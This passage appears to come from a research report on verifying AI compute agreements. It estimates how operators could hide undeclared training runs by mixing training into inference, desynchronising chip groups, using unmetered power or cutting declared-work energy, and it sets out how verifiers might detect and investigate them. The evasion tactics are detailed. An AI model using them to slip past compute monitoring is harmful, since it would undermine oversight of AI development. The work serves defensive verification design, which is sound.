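| Training in place of declared work | Electricity and heat totals | Missing results, rhythm, network traffic | The value of the declared work |
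| LoRA training mixed with inference | Some classifiers that use chip readings | A rule that looks for the brief weight update | 34–69% of training speed |
| Rare exchanges between groups of chips | Limits on traffic between groups | Electricity total, rhythm at rack meters | Sometimes a worse model |
| Power from an unmetered generator | Electricity total, rhythm at the building meter | Heat total, inspection | Fuel and equipment |

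None of these disguises alone satisfies every measurement, but Kimpson and colleagues simulated them one at a time and acknowledge that an operator could combine them.

Rare exchanges may be especially useful to an operator because they could weaken both the network traffic and power signals. Suppose 25 groups of chips train separately and exchange updates only occasionally. If their training steps drift out of sync, their power swings will partly cancel. The combined swing would typically be 5 times (√25) that of a single group, instead of 25 times. For the 4.5-megawatt run at the example site, the swing would fall from about 1.4 megawatts to 0.3. Kimpson and colleagues exclude training without synchronized steps from their study, so their detection rates don't apply here. Meters on individual racks might still detect each group's rhythm.

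An operator could combine this method with low-energy declared work to weaken the evidence from traffic, rhythm and total energy at the same time. Nobody appears to have tested this. The verifier's best evidence would then probably come from re-execution, rack meters and chip inspections.

An operator would find it harder to replace declared work with training if the verifier also recorded when results leave the building. The gateway that Cankaya and colleagues propose would timestamp the hashes it records. An operator that declared a million chatbot replies but served only half would have no matching traffic for the other half. It could try to fake that traffic by sending replies prepared in advance to invented customers, so the verifier might also need to check that a sample of the customers are real.

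Individually weak measurements can still deter a state that wants to keep its violation secret. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* argues that such a state has to get past every layer of detection on every attempt to avoid being caught. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from being caught exceeds the expected gain. But the state could secretly build a copy of the monitoring system, practice against it and use only the disguises that work reliably.

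### A disguised run at the example site

The hidden run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations over 90 days draws 4.5 megawatts on undeclared accelerators. Varying the work in each training step to blur its rhythm would raise this to about 8.7 megawatts, if the 93% overhead measured on a small model also applied here. That is well above the 4.9 megawatts that the verifier can reliably detect. The chance of an energy alarm would rise from 91% to more than 99.9%, and the operator would need about 6,200 undeclared accelerators instead of 3,200. The disguise would also increase network traffic. It makes as many weight updates per token as ordinary training, so processing 93% more tokens takes 93% more gradient exchanges.

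The operator could instead train more slowly. Spread over two years, the disguised run would average only 1.1 megawatts and have about an 18% chance of triggering the energy alarm. Parshall calculates that, under a strict agreement that slows AI progress, a run longer than roughly two years is not worth starting, because a run started later with better hardware and methods would finish first.

A faster way to hide the excess is to make the declared work use less energy. The site performs about 2.8 × 10<sup>19</sup> declared operations a second, so saving 0.31 picojoules on each would free 8.7 megawatts. In the A100 tests, the energy of a 16-bit operation varied by more than three times that saving, depending on the values multiplied. An operator serving real customers can't freely choose those values, but it can slow the clock or lower the chips' power limit, which saved 20% of the energy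 in the *Green500* tests. The 1% prediction error in the site's budget doesn't allow for an operator who saves energy deliberately.

Re-execution would prevent most of this if the verifier knew the clock speed. The remaining uncertainty would come from differences in energy per operation between the verifier's chips and the operator's. Kimpson and colleagues assume a difference of 0.05 picojoules, slightly more than the 0.02–0.04 they measured among chips of the same model. They also consider a difference of 0.2 picojoules, for chips from different manufacturers.

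| Energy saving the verifier can't rule out, per operation | Hidden power it could absorb | Chance that the 8.7-megawatt run still triggers an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 pJ | 1.4 MW | More than 99.9% |
| 0.2 pJ | 5.7 MW | 64% |
| 0.31 pJ | 8.7 MW | 5% |

These savings are based on A100 measurements, so the figures for a site full of newer chips are only illustrative. To get the result in the first row, the verifier would need to know the number format, the exact program and data, and the clock speed throughout the declared interval. It would also need evidence that the work ran during that interval. Separate meters on fans and other equipment would stop the operator from saving the energy there instead.

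### The missing joint experiment

As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have tested chip attestations together with two or more outside channels. The closest is Rahman and Tajdari's, which compared a desktop GPU's unsigned telemetry with readings from a smart plug, the only outside channel. The V100 experiment combined power, memory activity and traffic between chips, but took all three from the cards' own sensors.

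The other studies each used one outside channel. Gargiulo and Kulp suggest that their current probe could be part of a system that combines several sensors. Kimpson lists the lack of data on communication between chips as a limitation, and Kimpson and colleagues leave using several channels to future work.

As a first test, researchers could run honest and disguised work on a few servers that produce signed chip reports, while recording power, traffic and heat at the same time. This would show how strongly errors in the measurements are correlated and whether a disguise aimed at one channel disturbs another. But it could not show how thousands of servers behave together.

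### What to do after an alarm

Baker and colleagues describe responses to ambiguous evidence that start with a request for clarification and become more intrusive if doubts remain. If 8.7 megawatts are unexplained, the verifier should first check its own instruments. It could temporarily replace the building meter, add up the server readings, and compare the electricity used with the heat given off. If these all agree, the power use is probably real. If only the building meter reads high, it may be faulty, or a hidden branch may be drawing power.

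The verifier would then ask the operator for an explanation. Someone may have forgotten to declare a job, or a cooling fault may have made the chips use more energy. Baker and colleagues recommend a permanent commission of experts from both sides. Arms control agreements have used such commissions to settle similar questions quickly. A good explanation is one the verifier can test. For example, if the operator blames a cooling fault in one hall, the extra energy use should appear in that hall's readings and disappear after the repair.

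The verifier next re-runs a random sample of the declared work. If the sample also uses 8.7% more energy than predicted, the prediction was wrong and the excess is explained. If it uses the predicted amount, the excess is still unexplained, even if every result is correct. The verifier can also check more records than usual. If 1% of the records were false, 100 random checks would have a 63% chance of finding at least one false record, and 500 checks a 99% chance.

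An incorrect result can have causes other than cheating. In some models, a reply can depend on the other requests in its batch, so the verifier has to re-run the whole batch. Memory errors can also change a result. Baker and colleagues cite studies that found at most about 30 such errors per billion hours of device operation. At that rate, the example site would have around five errors in 90 days. Repeating the calculation should resolve most of these cases.

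If the excess remains, inspectors would need to examine the chips. In this case they would look for about 6,200 undeclared accelerators, which would fill 86 racks of 72. They could count the racks, trace the power cables and compare the chips' signed identifiers with the declaration. If the hidden work ran on declared chips, counting wouldn't reveal it, but inspectors could move current probes to those chips without warning. They could also interview engineers about whether the declaration matches the work they know about.

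Further steps would reveal more of the operator's secrets. A test that normally reports only pass or fail could release more detail, or more people could examine the code, starting with the operator's employees. As a last resort, inspectors could read the code themselves. An operator might refuse all of this, so Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could make refusal itself a violation.

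In an extreme case, the verifier could demand that the site shut down during the investigation. Baker and colleagues also suggest partial penalties for unresolved cases, because otherwise an operator could split a serious violation into a series of small ones, each too ambiguous to punish.

### What an alarm means and what false alarms cost

An alarm shows at most that something undeclared happened, which may not have been training. Kimpson compares an alarm from the current probe to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which starts an investigation but doesn't by itself establish a violation.

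Many alarms would be false if violations were rare. Suppose one site in a hundred hides a training run large enough for the energy test to catch 95% of the time, and the test wrongly flags 5% of honest sites. Only about 16% of the flagged sites would be hiding a training run. If the rhythm test made errors independently of the energy test, caught 87% of hidden runs and wrongly flagged 0.1% of honest sites, about 99% of the sites flagged by both tests would be hiding one. But an undeclared scientific program with a regular cycle could trigger both tests, so an inspection would still be needed after both raised an alarm.

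False alarms would also do harm. Testing each of 100 honest sites four times a year at a 5% false-alarm rate would produce 20 false alarms. At $2 per accelerator-hour, a price Baker and colleagues use for an H100, shutting down the example site would cost its operator about $3.4 million a day. Even without a shutdown, an investigation could expose trade secrets. Inspectors would lose time they could have spent on other sites, and people might take their next warning less seriously.

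*A system overview* warns that treating every technical fault as a violation could destroy the agreement, and cites the mistaken claims about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as an example of acting on ambiguous evidence. Dismissing every mismatch as a fault would also be dangerous, because an operator who expected this would have less reason to fear detection. The paper concludes that both sides should test the system for common false alarms and agree in advance on an investigation process that attributes each mismatch to either technical error or deliberate cheating. It leaves open the details of this process and the question of what inspectors could learn from the verification of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.
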